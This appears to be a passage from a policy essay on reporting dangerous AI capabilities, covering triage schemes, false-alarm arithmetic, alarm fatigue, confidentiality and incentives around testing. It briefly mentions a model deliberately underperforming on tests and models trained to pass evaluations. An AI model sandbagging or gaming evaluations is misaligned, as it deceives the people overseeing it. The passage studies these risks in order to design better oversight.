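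O'Brien and colleagues would start from the scheme CISA uses for software flaws. Staff answer a few questions, such as how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much it could harm the public, and the answers lead to a decision such as "track", "attend" or "act". An AI version would need rough numbers as well as labels, because one official might call an ability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand.

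Even a precise trigger will produce many false alarms if dangerous gains are rare. Suppose developers run 1,000 tests, 20 of which involve a real gain. If the tests catch 90% of real gains and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, they will produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

- Of the 20 real gains, 18 lead to a report and 2 go unnoticed.
- Of the other 980 cases, 98 also lead to a report.
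- The coordinator receives 116 reports, of which 18, or about 16%, are true.

Shutting down automatically after every report would therefore be a mistake about five times out of six. Ignoring the reports because most are false would be worse, since they include 18 of the 20 real gains. The sensible first response is a small step, such as running a second test and temporarily limiting who can use the model.

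If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it confirms about 16 of the 18 real gains and 10 of the 98 false alarms. About 62% of the remaining reports are then true, which is enough to justify a more disruptive response. But the second test also misses about two real gains, so the coordinator should keep watching the models it clears. A second test helps much less if both tests have the same weakness, for example because the model deliberately underperforms on each. That is a good reason for the government to have its own testers, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

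The share of true reports also depends on how often tests involve a real gain. If 20 in every 100 tests did, rather than 2, about 69% of reports would be true at the same accuracy. Reports should therefore include the reason for the test. An alarming score on a routine check is weaker evidence than the same score on a test that an engineer requested after seeing the model do something surprising.

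Alarm fatigue is still a danger if the office receives 1,000 reports a year and has only 15 staff. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, an American service that has had trouble managing reports of child sexual abuse material. They suggest standard forms, and electronic signatures that would flag reports from AI companies, established evaluators and known experts as high priority. This would save time, but it could also give an unknown researcher's report low priority. The office could reduce that risk by reading a random sample of the low-priority reports in full.

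### Secrets, and reasons not to look

Companies may also worry that the government will leak what they report. O’Brien and colleagues would keep model architectures, training data and training techniques out of the reports. The leader of the hypothetical thirty-person project could then report what the model can do without explaining how the team achieved it. O’Brien and colleagues would also exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and have the government share with other agencies only what those agencies need.

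This solves much of the problem, but like Anthropic's rule against discussing architectures with METR, it would leave out any design that made a model harder to monitor. The proposed form also includes the location and provider of the computers used in training. The coordinator would then hold a list of the most dangerous models and where they were trained, which would be a target for foreign spies. O'Brien and colleagues call for extremely robust security, but it would be safer to collect locations only when an investigator needs them.

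A duty to report findings also gives companies a motive to avoid finding anything. Requiring tests at fixed intervals and compute triggers helps because companies must then test whether or not anyone expects a bad result. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees who learn that their company has skipped a test should be able to tell an internal audit team, an ethics board or a regulator. O'Brien and colleagues want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and ways to check whether a report is complete.

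Proponents also want legal protection for people who test and report, because testing can itself be illegal. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear weapons secrets may commit a crime by receiving them. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Without clear protection, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a company not to run such tests.

A company may also run the required tests but train its models to pass them. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret test questions and long, varied tests run by people, which are harder to train for. These help against known dangers, but a secret test can still measure the wrong ability. A reporting rule could therefore require anyone who develops a new training method to tell the testers which abilities it might improve, even if the method stays secret. In the thirty-person project, telling the testers "it may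 be much better at tasks that last for days" would have been enough.
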